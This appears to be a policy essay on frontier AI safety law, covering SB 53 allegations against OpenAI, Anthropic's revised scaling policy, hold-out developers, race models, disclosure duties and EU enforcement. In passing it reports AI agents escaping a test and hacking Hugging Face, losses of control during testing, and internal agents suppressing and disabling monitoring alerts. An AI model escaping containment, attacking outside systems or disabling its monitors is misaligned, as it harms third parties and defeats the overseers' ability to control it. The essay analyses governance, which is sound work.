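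OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. According to Gallagher, it also said it had no robust way to measure this ability. This is the weak point in OpenAI's defence, because a safeguard may never apply if it depends on a condition the company can't measure reliably. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, concluded that the wording wasn't ambiguous. To its credit, OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework.

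*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), published in Fortune, reported a further allegation that Midas made in September. Capital.ro's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* relays the details. In May, OpenAI had published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, in which it promised to rate each new model from one to three for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Midas says that OpenAI published no such ratings for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

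OpenAI denies breaking the law. It assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, and says that the newer document explains how its practices correspond to regulation. But the Preparedness Framework has no separate category for loss of control, so at least one of the four ratings seems to have no equivalent. If a court agreed with Midas, the maximum penalty would be $3 million if it counted the three models, or $12 million if it counted the twelve missing ratings.

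No court has ruled on either allegation. Only California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can sue for these penalties. His best-known action is the subpoena he served on OpenAI in September over the July attack in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) says his department was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California law.

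California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. In a statement quoted in the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he blamed a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem every major lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

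The older laws may be more useful to Bonta. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits, whereas SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

SB 53 is also poorly suited to the attack. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a loss of control is a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. Developers must also report when a model deceives them to get around safety controls, or when a catastrophic risk materialises. OpenAI could therefore have legally left many of these losses of control unreported.

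OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, the state's AI safety law (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, August 2026). Its proposal would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information (quoted in Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

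### Satisfying the text and missing the purpose

The sociologist of law Doreen McBarnet used the term "creative compliance" to describe how people use the letter of a rule to defeat its purpose. Many of her examples came from tax and accounting. British law once required companies to include their subsidiaries' debts in group accounts, and defined a subsidiary by share ownership and control of the board. Companies responded by borrowing through businesses that they controlled in practice but that fell just outside the definition.

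The American sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how employers responded to civil rights law. The law banned discrimination but gave little detail about what a fair employer had to do, so employers set up equal opportunity offices, written policies and complaint procedures. These are examples of symbolic compliance, visible signs of obedience that may or may not change who a company hires and promotes. Edelman found that judges gradually came to accept them as evidence of compliance.

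A company can comply creatively only if a rule is fairly precise, because it has to know what the rule allows. Symbolic compliance is easier when the rule is vague, so rewriting a law to prevent one kind of compliance can encourage the other.

xAI's framework shows the trouble with precise lines. In August 2025, xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. According to Gallagher, it released a coding model a week later that scored 71.9 percent, and argued that the threshold didn't apply to coding models. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent. xAI may have made that model more honest, or it may have worked on it only until it passed. Outsiders can't tell from the score, just as a factory reading slightly below the pollution limit in Gujarat could have been true or false.

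Google's case depended on what counts as a new model. In February 2026, it updated Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, which then scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1. Google had promised new safety evaluations after any material increase in performance. When Midas asked about them, Google first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later that it had done additional ones. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Midas suspects that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. If Google did the additional evaluations, it kept the substance of its promise, but it hadn't shown publicly that it did them.

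SB 53 leaves more room for symbolic compliance, because a company can cover all the required topics without committing to anything that would stop a release. As with voluntary pledges, companies also have an incentive to promise less, because promising more raises their risk of punishment.

None of this proves bad faith, since Midas looks for violations and picked these cases. Even a symbolic framework gives employees something to hold the company to.

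### Anthropic's revised safety policy

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to put certain safeguards in place or pause if a model reached a given level of dangerous capability. Just before SB 53 took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes this framework as significantly thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. On her account, Anthropic could break the detailed promises in its voluntary policy without breaking SB 53. The Future of Life Institute notes that the framework does set out how Anthropic detects serious incidents and reports them to the authorities.

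In February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the promise to pause whenever the company couldn't meet its safety thresholds. When considering a pause, Anthropic would now take into account what its competitors were doing.

Gallagher reports two main reasons that Anthropic gave. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He didn't believe this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements.

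Karnofsky's reason is that when a single test result can trigger an automatic pause, the people who interpret the test are under great pressure to find the model harmless. In an earlier example, a two-month delay cost a developer $1 billion. Without the automatic pause, the people interpreting the test can report a danger more freely. An honest warning that doesn't trigger a pause might be more useful than a pause that a company avoids by misreading its tests.

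But Anthropic could also have relieved this pressure by letting an independent body interpret the tests. That would have kept the pause but wouldn't have addressed Kaplan's point about competitors. If Anthropic paused for six months and its rivals didn't, the rivals' models might be just as dangerous, and Anthropic would have less influence over the industry. But if every developer reasons this way, each will abandon its safeguards at about the time they start to require sacrifices.

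In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework that allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's retreat came ten months later. One of the Institute's reviewers wrote that this retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board", which gives Anthropic too much of the blame.

SB 53 could not have prevented the revision. Even if the pause had been in Anthropic's legal framework, the company could have removed it by publishing and justifying the change. The duty to publish at least lets customers, journalists and legislators see the change. Anthropic's revision drew plenty of criticism, but ten months later the company had not restored the pause.

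### Models used only inside the company

A developer can use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that staff often use versions with fewer safeguards and give those versions access that no customer would get, such as permission to edit the company's code or start training runs. The public learns little about this use because there are no customers to complain and no outside researchers to test the model.

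Kwon and Casper found gaps in the EU's rules and in both the California and New York laws:

- **Scope.** The state laws cover models that a developer uses "extensively" inside the company, but don't define the word. The EU's Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, with an exception for those it develops and uses solely for scientific research.
- **Timing.** Developers can change internal models continuously. California and New York ask for quarterly summaries of the risks but don't specify which changes call for a new assessment in between.
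- **Information.** The states receive summaries, not the underlying test results, and neither law provides for independent checks.

Suppose a developer starts using a new model internally on 2 January, updates it every week and sends its summary on 31 March. By then the model has changed twelve times, and California has only the developer's description of it. The developer can also propose another reasonable schedule. It doesn't have to publish a report on the model until it offers the model to outsiders, as Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers* explains.

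Developers haven't filled the gap through their own practice. OpenAI was the only company in the 2026 index to disclose how its external testing related to internal use, and it said outsiders finished testing only "after some period of broad internal use". There is already evidence that internal use carries risks. According to the Associated Press, Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's report in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

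Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that developers disclose what their internal models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards apply and who is in charge. They accept that disclosure has risks. A detailed account of which systems an internal model can reach would interest spies as well as regulators, so some of it belongs in confidential reports. Regulation could also slow useful safety work, because researchers sometimes have to remove a model's safeguards to test what it can do. A rule could allow this inside a sealed test environment and still require an assessment before staff use the model for everyday work.

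### Documents and conduct

It is much harder to find out whether published frameworks change how a developer behaves than to count them. OpenAI ranked first for risk assessment in the 2026 index, which used evidence up to 3 June, and its agents attacked Hugging Face the following month. Anthropic ranked first overall and disclosed in July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests.

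The scores still have some value. Developers with the most capable models have more to contain, and those that monitor their models closely will find more incidents to report, while a developer that never looked would have none to report.

To judge a developer's conduct, outsiders need evidence that the developer hasn't selected, such as test logs, internal messages and employee testimony. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. If his case goes ahead, the court can order OpenAI to hand over much more, and the state could then compare what the company promised with what its staff did in the weeks before the attack.

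## How much risk remains when one developer stays out

Meta refused to sign the EU's Code, and some developers work in countries where a rule may not reach them at all. One such hold-out can ruin a rule or barely matter, depending on how the developers' separate efforts combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished three ways in which individual efforts can produce a benefit that everyone shares:

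- Under the sum rule, everyone's efforts add up. Accidents that a developer can cause by itself, such as losing control of its own model, roughly fit this rule, because each developer that takes more care removes its own part of the danger.
- Under the weakest-link rule, only the lowest effort counts, just as a sea wall is only as good as its lowest section. Deliberate misuse is close to this. Someone who wants help making a weapon can try every model, and if four refuse, the fifth may be enough.
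- Under the best-shot rule, only the highest effort counts. If one developer finds a flaw in software that everyone uses and publishes a repair, the whole world can install it, whatever the other four did.

Hirshleifer argued that people shirk least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule, where each can hope that someone else will do the work. Harrison and Hirshleifer's experiments strongly supported this (*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, 1989).

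That is only mildly reassuring about misuse. The incentive affects a developer only if it would itself suffer from the disaster and knows it. When one developer refuses to improve its safeguards, the same logic also discourages the others, who gain nothing by strengthening their own. However, a badly guarded model is harmless if it isn't capable enough to help with a weapon, so the capabilities of the hold-out's model matter as much as its safeguards.

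### Five developers with a 2 percent risk each

Suppose each of five developers has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe over the next ten years, independently of the others. Multiplying each developer's chance of avoiding one gives 0.98^5, or about a 90.4 percent chance that none of them causes a catastrophe. The total risk is therefore about 9.6 percent.

A rule that cuts each of five developers' risk from 2 percent to 0.2 percent would bring the total down from 10 percent to 1.0 percent if everyone followed it. If four follow it and the fifth stays at 2 percent, the total is 2.8 percent, so one hold-out removes about a fifth of the rule's benefit.

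Suppose instead that all five developers follow the rule but make only 80 percent of the reduction. Each ends up at 0.56 percent, and the total is again 2.8 percent. The totals are almost the same because small, independent risks nearly add up: 4 × 0.2 + 2 and 5 × 0.56 both equal 2.8. A government that won over the hold-out by dropping a fifth of its demands would therefore barely change the total risk.

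This changes when the holdout is unusual or the risks are connected. In each row of the table, full compliance cuts a developer's own risk by 90 percent.

| Case | Total risk with no rule | Four comply fully, one stays out | All five make 80% of the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, independent risks of 2% | 9.6% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| The hold-out gains customers and its risk doubles to 4% | 9.6% | 4.8% | 2.8% |
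| The hold-out was the riskiest from the start (6%, others 1%) | 9.7% | 6.4% | 2.8% |
| The hold-out has a weaker model (0.5%, others 2%) | 8.2% | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| All five would fail in the same circumstances (2%) | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.6% |

If the hold-out is the most dangerous developer, 80 percent coverage leaves about two thirds of the risk in place. Binding that developer alone would be better, cutting the total risk to 4.5 percent. But if the hold-out has a weaker model, full compliance by the other four is better than partial compliance by everyone.

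In the last row, all five developers rely on the same flawed safety method. If four of them replace it, that does not reduce the risk while the fifth can still fail, so the sum rule becomes the weakest-link rule.

In the basic example, the rule does more harm than good only if the hold-out's risk rises above about 8.9 percent, nearly four and a half times its starting level. If risk grew in proportion to the number of customers and each developer began with a fifth of the market, the hold-out would need almost 90 percent of the market to reach that level, which seems unlikely. But the hold-out might also use the extra revenue to build a more capable and more dangerous model, and its risk could then rise much faster than its sales.

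### The argument that restraint helps the less careful

David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, argued after the release of the Chinese model Kimi K3 that the United States can't afford to slow down AI development with excessive regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. A fuller version of the argument goes like this:

1. Following a safety rule costs a developer money or time.
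2. A developer that stays out avoids this cost, so it gains customers, investment or a technical lead.
3. Developers that stay out are, on average, less careful than those that join.
4. AI development therefore shifts from more careful developers to less careful ones.
5. This shift adds more risk than the rule removes.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly argues that countries willing to ignore safety may be the first to build superintelligence, and that regulation can restrain a race inside one state but is hard to apply beyond it.

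Compliance costs vary a lot. A company with billions in revenue can easily afford to write a safety framework, but a two-month delay could lose it many customers.

Developers that stay out of a voluntary rule are plausibly less careful than those that sign, because a developer that already takes precautions gives up little by signing. But a developer may fall outside a law simply because of where it operates.

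The last step is the weakest, because the rule still reduces total risk unless enough work moves to careless developers to cancel what the others achieved. Whether that much work moves depends on how the hold-out reacts, which the five-developer calculation can't predict.

### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so choosing more safety makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

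Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e to a team, where e measures the enmity between teams. When e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, reducing safety by a small amount x raises a team's chance of winning by x/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the cut also adds a risk of x in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, where n is the number of teams. Each team therefore chooses the safety level at which these two effects balance, s = µ/(e × n), or full safety if that formula gives more than 1.

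With µ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, the safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. Halving the enmity (e) among the five lowers it to 60 percent. These numbers are extreme because the model assumes that there is a single winner and that every precaution slows a team down, but they show how developers who all fear a disaster can still make one likely.

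When every team knows every other team's capability, the leader can choose a safety level of up to its lead divided by e before the second-place team would rather overtake it. If e is 1 and the lead is 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent.

Armstrong and colleagues didn't consider a rule that binds only one team, but their model extends easily to two teams with a rule on the leader. If the rule requires a safety level of 0.5, the other team can win with any level below 0.2, and the rule backfires, as the argument predicts, raising the chance of disaster to about 80 percent. If the rule requires 0.9, the other team still wins, but it can do so with a safety level of almost 0.6, so the chance of disaster falls to about 40 percent.

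In this version, the rule backfires only if the safety level it requires is less than twice the leader's original lead. A strict rule on one developer can therefore be safer than a mild one. This result assumes that the hold-out fears a disaster as much as everyone else does. If it thinks the danger is imaginary, a stricter rule would let it win by a larger margin.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) describes a related problem involving companies that build general-purpose models and companies that adapt them for particular uses. Weak regulation of the wrong group can make AI less safe, but regulating both can avoid this.

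In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimated how rivals might respond when one of three labs slows down. In the paper's example, each lab puts 50 percent of its computing power into making its models more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. If all three cut that share almost to zero, the chance falls to 6 percent. If only one does, the other two reduce their shares to 35 percent and the chance falls to 57 percent. One lab's restraint therefore achieves 27 percent of the risk reduction that a rule binding all three would.

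If the other two labs had stayed at 50 percent, the chance would have been about 61 percent, so their response helps slightly. Gan found that rivals could speed up instead if winning the race was worth less relative to everything else the labs stood to lose. He took the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calls his figures illustrative.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people who were behind in a simulated race tended to choose the unsafe option more often. If developers behave the same way, a hold-out that trails the leaders could be reckless. But if a rule on the leaders helps the hold-out catch up, the hold-out may take fewer risks, while a compliant developer that has fallen behind may start cutting corners on safety wherever the rule doesn't apply.

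### What happened when carbon rules covered only some countries

Climate policy has faced the same objection for decades. If Europe charges steelworks for their carbon emissions and other countries don't, production may move abroad. Economists call this carbon leakage and measure it as the increase in emissions abroad divided by the reduction at home. A rate of 100 percent would mean that the rule had not reduced total emissions.

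*The role of border carbon adjustment in unilateral climate policy* (Böhringer, Balistreri and Rutherford, 2012) compared twelve economic models, whose predictions of leakage ranged from 5 to 19 percent and averaged 12 percent. Studies of what happened in practice have had mixed results. *Does the EU ETS cause carbon leakage in European manufacturing?* (Naegele and Zaklan, 2019) found no evidence that Europe's carbon market had caused leakage. *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2015) estimated that countries with binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol imported about 8 percent more carbon, embodied in goods, from countries without them.

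In the five-developer example, the four that comply reduce their risks by a combined 7.2 percentage points. If 12 percent of the removed risk leaked to the hold-out, its own risk would rise to about 2.9 percent and the total would be 3.6 percent instead of 2.8. The case in which the hold-out's risk doubled corresponds to 28 percent leakage. Leakage would have to reach about 96 percent to cancel the benefit of compliance.

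But leakage could happen more easily in AI than in steel. A steelworks takes years to build, while a software company can switch to another model in an afternoon. Europe also gave free emission permits to many of the industries most exposed to foreign competition, so the lack of measured leakage is weak evidence of what a stricter policy would have done. On the other hand, carbon costs can be a large part of the price of steel, while a safety duty that costs $300 million a year is less than 1 percent of revenue for a developer that earns $40 billion. A cheap reporting duty would probably cause little leakage, but a long delay could cause leakage well above anything in the carbon studies.

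### How far open-weight and Chinese models trail

American officials worry most about Chinese hold-outs such as Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Many of these developers' best models are open-weight, so anyone can download, run and modify them, and strip out the safeguards. The White House's voluntary reviews reportedly covered only certain closed models at first, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

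Most estimates put leading open-weight models four to eight months behind the leading closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested their ability to carry out cyberattacks and puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this model, released in June, was about as capable in cyber as an American model from February and about as capable overall as one from December. CAISI put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*.

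It is less clear whether the gap is closing. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from the research group Epoch AI, puts the average overall lag at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. In October 2026, it put the lag in cyber abilities at six to seven months. Public tests may also understate the gap, because developers can prepare for them. *How far behind are open models* estimates that the real gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks show.

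The available tests offer some evidence that hold-outs are less careful. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused to help develop working attacks on software. It also answered sensitive biological questions much more often than the American models CAISI tested. AISI and CAISI found in a joint test that Kimi K3 also helped develop working attacks on software.

### What a rule on the leaders still achieves

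Even if a developer that stays out eventually matches everything the leaders can do, a rule on the leaders still gives others time to prepare. AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time for cyber defenders.

Suppose a new model can find flaws in hospital software that will take a year to repair. There is a 1 percent chance of a disastrous attack in each month that attackers can use an unguarded model with this ability. With no safeguards anywhere, the risk over the year is 11.4 percent. If the leaders guard their models and the hold-out takes six months to catch up, attackers can use such a model for only the last six months, and the risk falls to 5.9 percent. If the hold-out catches up in four months, the risk is 7.7 percent.

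But the delay lowers the risk only if defenders start repairs before the open-weight model appears. Otherwise, the same 11.4 percent risk arrives six months later.

Safeguards preserve this preparation time better than delays do. If a rule delays the leaders' releases by two months and the hold-out keeps its pace, defenders get the new tools four months before attackers get similar ones, instead of six. But slowing the leaders may also slow the hold-out if it relies on distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation may help explain Kimi K3's weakness at cyberattacks.

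Most of the newest risks also come from the leading developers' models. In the joint AISI and CAISI test described by The Decoder, models had to exploit 41 flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser. The leading American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases, and Kimi K3 in none. A rule that covers the leaders therefore covers the only developers whose models succeeded in this test. Similarly, in the five-developer table, total risk was only 1.3 percent when the hold-out had a weaker model.

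This reply works until the hold-out's model is good enough to do serious harm. After that, it matters much less that other models are better. In the same assessment, Kimi K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in one of ten attempts. Epoch AI reported in October that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

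Governments can also bring holdouts in later. When 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals in 1987, China and India stayed out. The protocol restricted trade in the chemicals with non-members and gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, and members later set up a fund to help with the costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified it. Chemical companies could sell substitutes, but a dangerous AI capability may have no safe substitute, so AI developers may be harder to persuade.

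Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, studied when two competing firms would slow down without government intervention. In their model, safety research advances at a steady rate, and both firms risk a disaster whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research. If the danger is high enough, the leader races to a chosen distance ahead of safety research and then pauses. The follower keeps racing until it catches up with the leader, and then both may pause until safety research catches up. If the danger is low, both firms race forever. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible.

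On this account, a hold-out that is behind has good reason to refuse now and agree later, so an early refusal doesn't prove that it will never join. Fudenberg and Koh also found that hidden capabilities make a joint slowdown harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, knowing everyone's capability increases the risk. With two teams and µ and e at 1, it raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 67 percent. The results probably differ because the teams in that model choose a safety level once and can't respond to each other afterwards, whereas real developers can.

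Some hold-outs may never agree to join, and governments would have to slow them down in other ways, such as limiting their access to computing power. Even a hold-out that joins can't take back the open-weight models it has already released.

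## Disclosure duties, rising penalties and opt-in protection

Some rules lose most of their value when one developer stays out, while others lose very little. A rule's robustness to partial compliance is measured by dividing the share of its protection that disappears when some developers drop out by the share of developers that dropped out. A lower ratio means a more robust rule.

In the calculation with five developers, one hold-out is 20 percent of the industry. If it poses average risk, the rule loses about 21 percent of its protection, so the ratio of protection lost to industry share is about 1. If it is the riskiest developer, the loss is 62 percent and the ratio is about 3. If its model is weaker than the others, the ratio is only 0.3.

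The ratio also applies to duties. Suppose a rule requires ten tests, and half of the dangerous models they catch are caught only by the first. A developer that skips only the first test drops 10 percent of its duties but removes 50 percent of the protection, a ratio of 5.

Governments can't choose which developers hold out, but they can design rules so that a hold-out does less damage.

### When silence counts as bad news

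A disclosure duty requires a developer to publish facts about its models but not to change them. It can work even when some developers don't comply, because their silence may also be informative. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed this in 1981 for sellers who know the quality of their goods when buyers don't.

Suppose five developers have safety scores of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and each knows only its own. If nobody publishes a score, customers assume that every developer is average, at 6. Then:

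1. The developer at 10 publishes, because customers are underrating it.
2. The average of the silent developers falls to 5, so the developers at 8 and 6 publish too.
3. The last two average 3, so the developer at 4 publishes.
4. Only the developer at 2 is still silent, and customers can work out why.

Economists call this unravelling. If it works perfectly, the ratio is zero, because customers learn as much from the worst developer's silence as they would from its score.

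In practice, disclosure works only if publishing is a small burden. If the burden is equivalent to losing 1.5 points of reputation, the developer at 4 stays silent because publishing would gain it only 1 point, and customers can't tell it from the developer at 2.

Customers also have to notice when a company discloses nothing, and be suspicious of it. Before American law required nutrition labels, low-fat salad dressings carried them voluntarily, but most fatty ones didn't. The economist Alan Mathios found in 2000 that the fattiest dressings lost sales once labels became compulsory, so shoppers hadn't already assumed the worst about unlabeled dressings.

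The most important condition is that someone can check the claims. In Grossman's and Milgrom's models, sellers can be silent or vague, but they can't lie. If the developer at 2 can claim a 10 without risk, so can everyone else, and customers will go back to assuming 6. Lying therefore makes honest disclosures worthless too, and the ratio can rise above 1.

Many safety claims are hard for outsiders to check. In an open letter to European leaders, several campaign groups and researchers pointed out that the AI Act's most demanding duties rely on what providers say about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

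The Act's rules on training data show that developers can lose little by not disclosing. Providers of general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training data since August 2025. A year later, Mondaq reports, the European Commission wrote to more than 30 companies that hadn't published a detailed one. Some may have been relying on the extra two years the Act gives older models, but the companies' customers evidently hadn't forced them to publish.

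A legal duty to disclose makes failing to disclose a violation, which officials can detect from their own records. New York can easily prove that a developer never filed its disclosure statement, although the penalty of $1,000 a day comes to only $365,000 a year. Proving that a statement is false requires evidence from another source.

### Reports from inside and outside a silent company

Incident reports can supply some of that evidence. A company can hide a failed test more easily than an accident, because an accident may have victims who know about it. Hugging Face, for example, disclosed the July attack on its systems before OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. If OpenAI had stayed silent, investigators could still have started from Hugging Face's records. California's SB 53 makes use of what victims know by requiring the state's emergency services office to accept incident reports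 from the public as well as from developers.

The EU's experience shows that separate reports can leave gaps in what a regulator knows. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their summer incidents before the public heard of them, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). Yet in November, EU technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the Commission still had no overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and the companies themselves didn't always know what their agents were doing, ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported.

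Employees can reveal what a company hides. Suppose 20 people know that a developer is ignoring its safety plan, and each has a 5 percent chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will. If the regulator acts on the report, that is far above the 25 percent chance of punishment that made a $1.2 billion fine effective in the earlier example. If fear of dismissal cuts each person's chance of reporting to 1 percent, the chance of at least one report falls to 18 percent, which is too low for the fine to be effective. Both figures are probably lower in practice, because colleagues have the same managers and often own stock in the company.

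Since August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has offered several ways to report a violation, which Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes:

- Employees, contractors and others who work with model providers can report anonymously and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox.
- Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain about the provider, but they have to identify themselves.
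- Anyone can complain about certain AI systems, again not anonymously, but this tool doesn't cover the duties of model providers.

The lack of anonymity is a weakness because a company that builds on a model may know the model's faults well but hesitate to accuse a supplier it depends on.

California's SB 53 mainly protects whistleblowers who work on safety risks, so an accountant who notices that the company never spent its safety budget would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

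Whistleblowers can only report what someone in the company has found. If a developer never tests for a danger, its employees have no findings to report, so a disclosure duty works best alongside a duty to test.

### The enforcement pyramid

Even when everyone knows which company is holding out, a regulator has to change that company's behaviour. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed that regulators begin with persuasion and get tougher only if a company doesn't respond. They drew this as a pyramid. Persuasion is at the base, where most cases end, warnings and fines are above it, and the loss of a licence is at the top. When the company starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down.

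Persuasion takes few resources and keeps the goodwill of companies that would have complied anyway. It works on reluctant companies because they can see that penalties will follow if they don't comply. Intermediate penalties matter too, because companies know that a regulator that can only impose a ban will hesitate to use it for a minor violation.

The pyramid works well when only a few developers refuse to comply. Suppose a regulator can investigate two developers at a time, and each investigation takes six months and ends in full compliance. If one of five equally risky developers refuses, the public loses half a year of that developer's compliance, or 10 percent of the year's total protection. The ratio of protection lost (10 percent) to developers refusing (20 percent) is 0.5.

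If all five refuse, only the first two comply for any part of the year. The public loses 80 percent of the protection, and the ratio rises to 0.8. A developer that expects the others to refuse can also expect its own investigation to come later.

The AI Office is small, with 145 staff, of whom 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, according to Soares (2026), *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The Commission has proposed adding 38 staff.

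The EU's powers over general-purpose models fit the pyramid fairly well. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls dialogue the "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for when dialogue isn't enough.

| Step | What the Commission can do | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Discuss a provider's practices informally | Regular since August 2025 |
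| Information request | Demand documents and answers | More than 30 companies in August; OpenAI and Anthropic again in the autumn |
| Model evaluation | Test a model itself or through independent experts | None announced |
| Corrective measures | Require safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None announced |
| Fine | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None announced |

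The order of the last two steps is debatable, because a long withdrawal can cost a developer more than the largest fine. Ayres and Braithwaite also rank the loss of a licence above fines.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) also lets the Commission keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings for a fine. The Commission must have preliminary evidence of a violation, and there must be an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety. Normally, a provider has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings before the Commission can fine it.

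Under the same regulation, an evaluation gives the Commission much more power than a request for documents. The Commission can ask for a model's weights, the computers that run it and any access the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logging that would show what the testers are doing, which makes it harder for a developer to prepare its model for the tests. When choosing outside experts, the Commission has to consider any contracts they had with providers over at least the previous year. It is building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

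### What the Commission has asked for since August

The Commission's power to enforce these rules began on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because a Commission spokesman confirmed on 26 August that the requests had gone out, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post by Virkkunen that weekend, which is quoted in Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026).

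The Commission sent one set of requests to developers of some of the most advanced models. Virkkunen said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission wanted to know how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release. She didn't name the companies. Some providers received no request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them.

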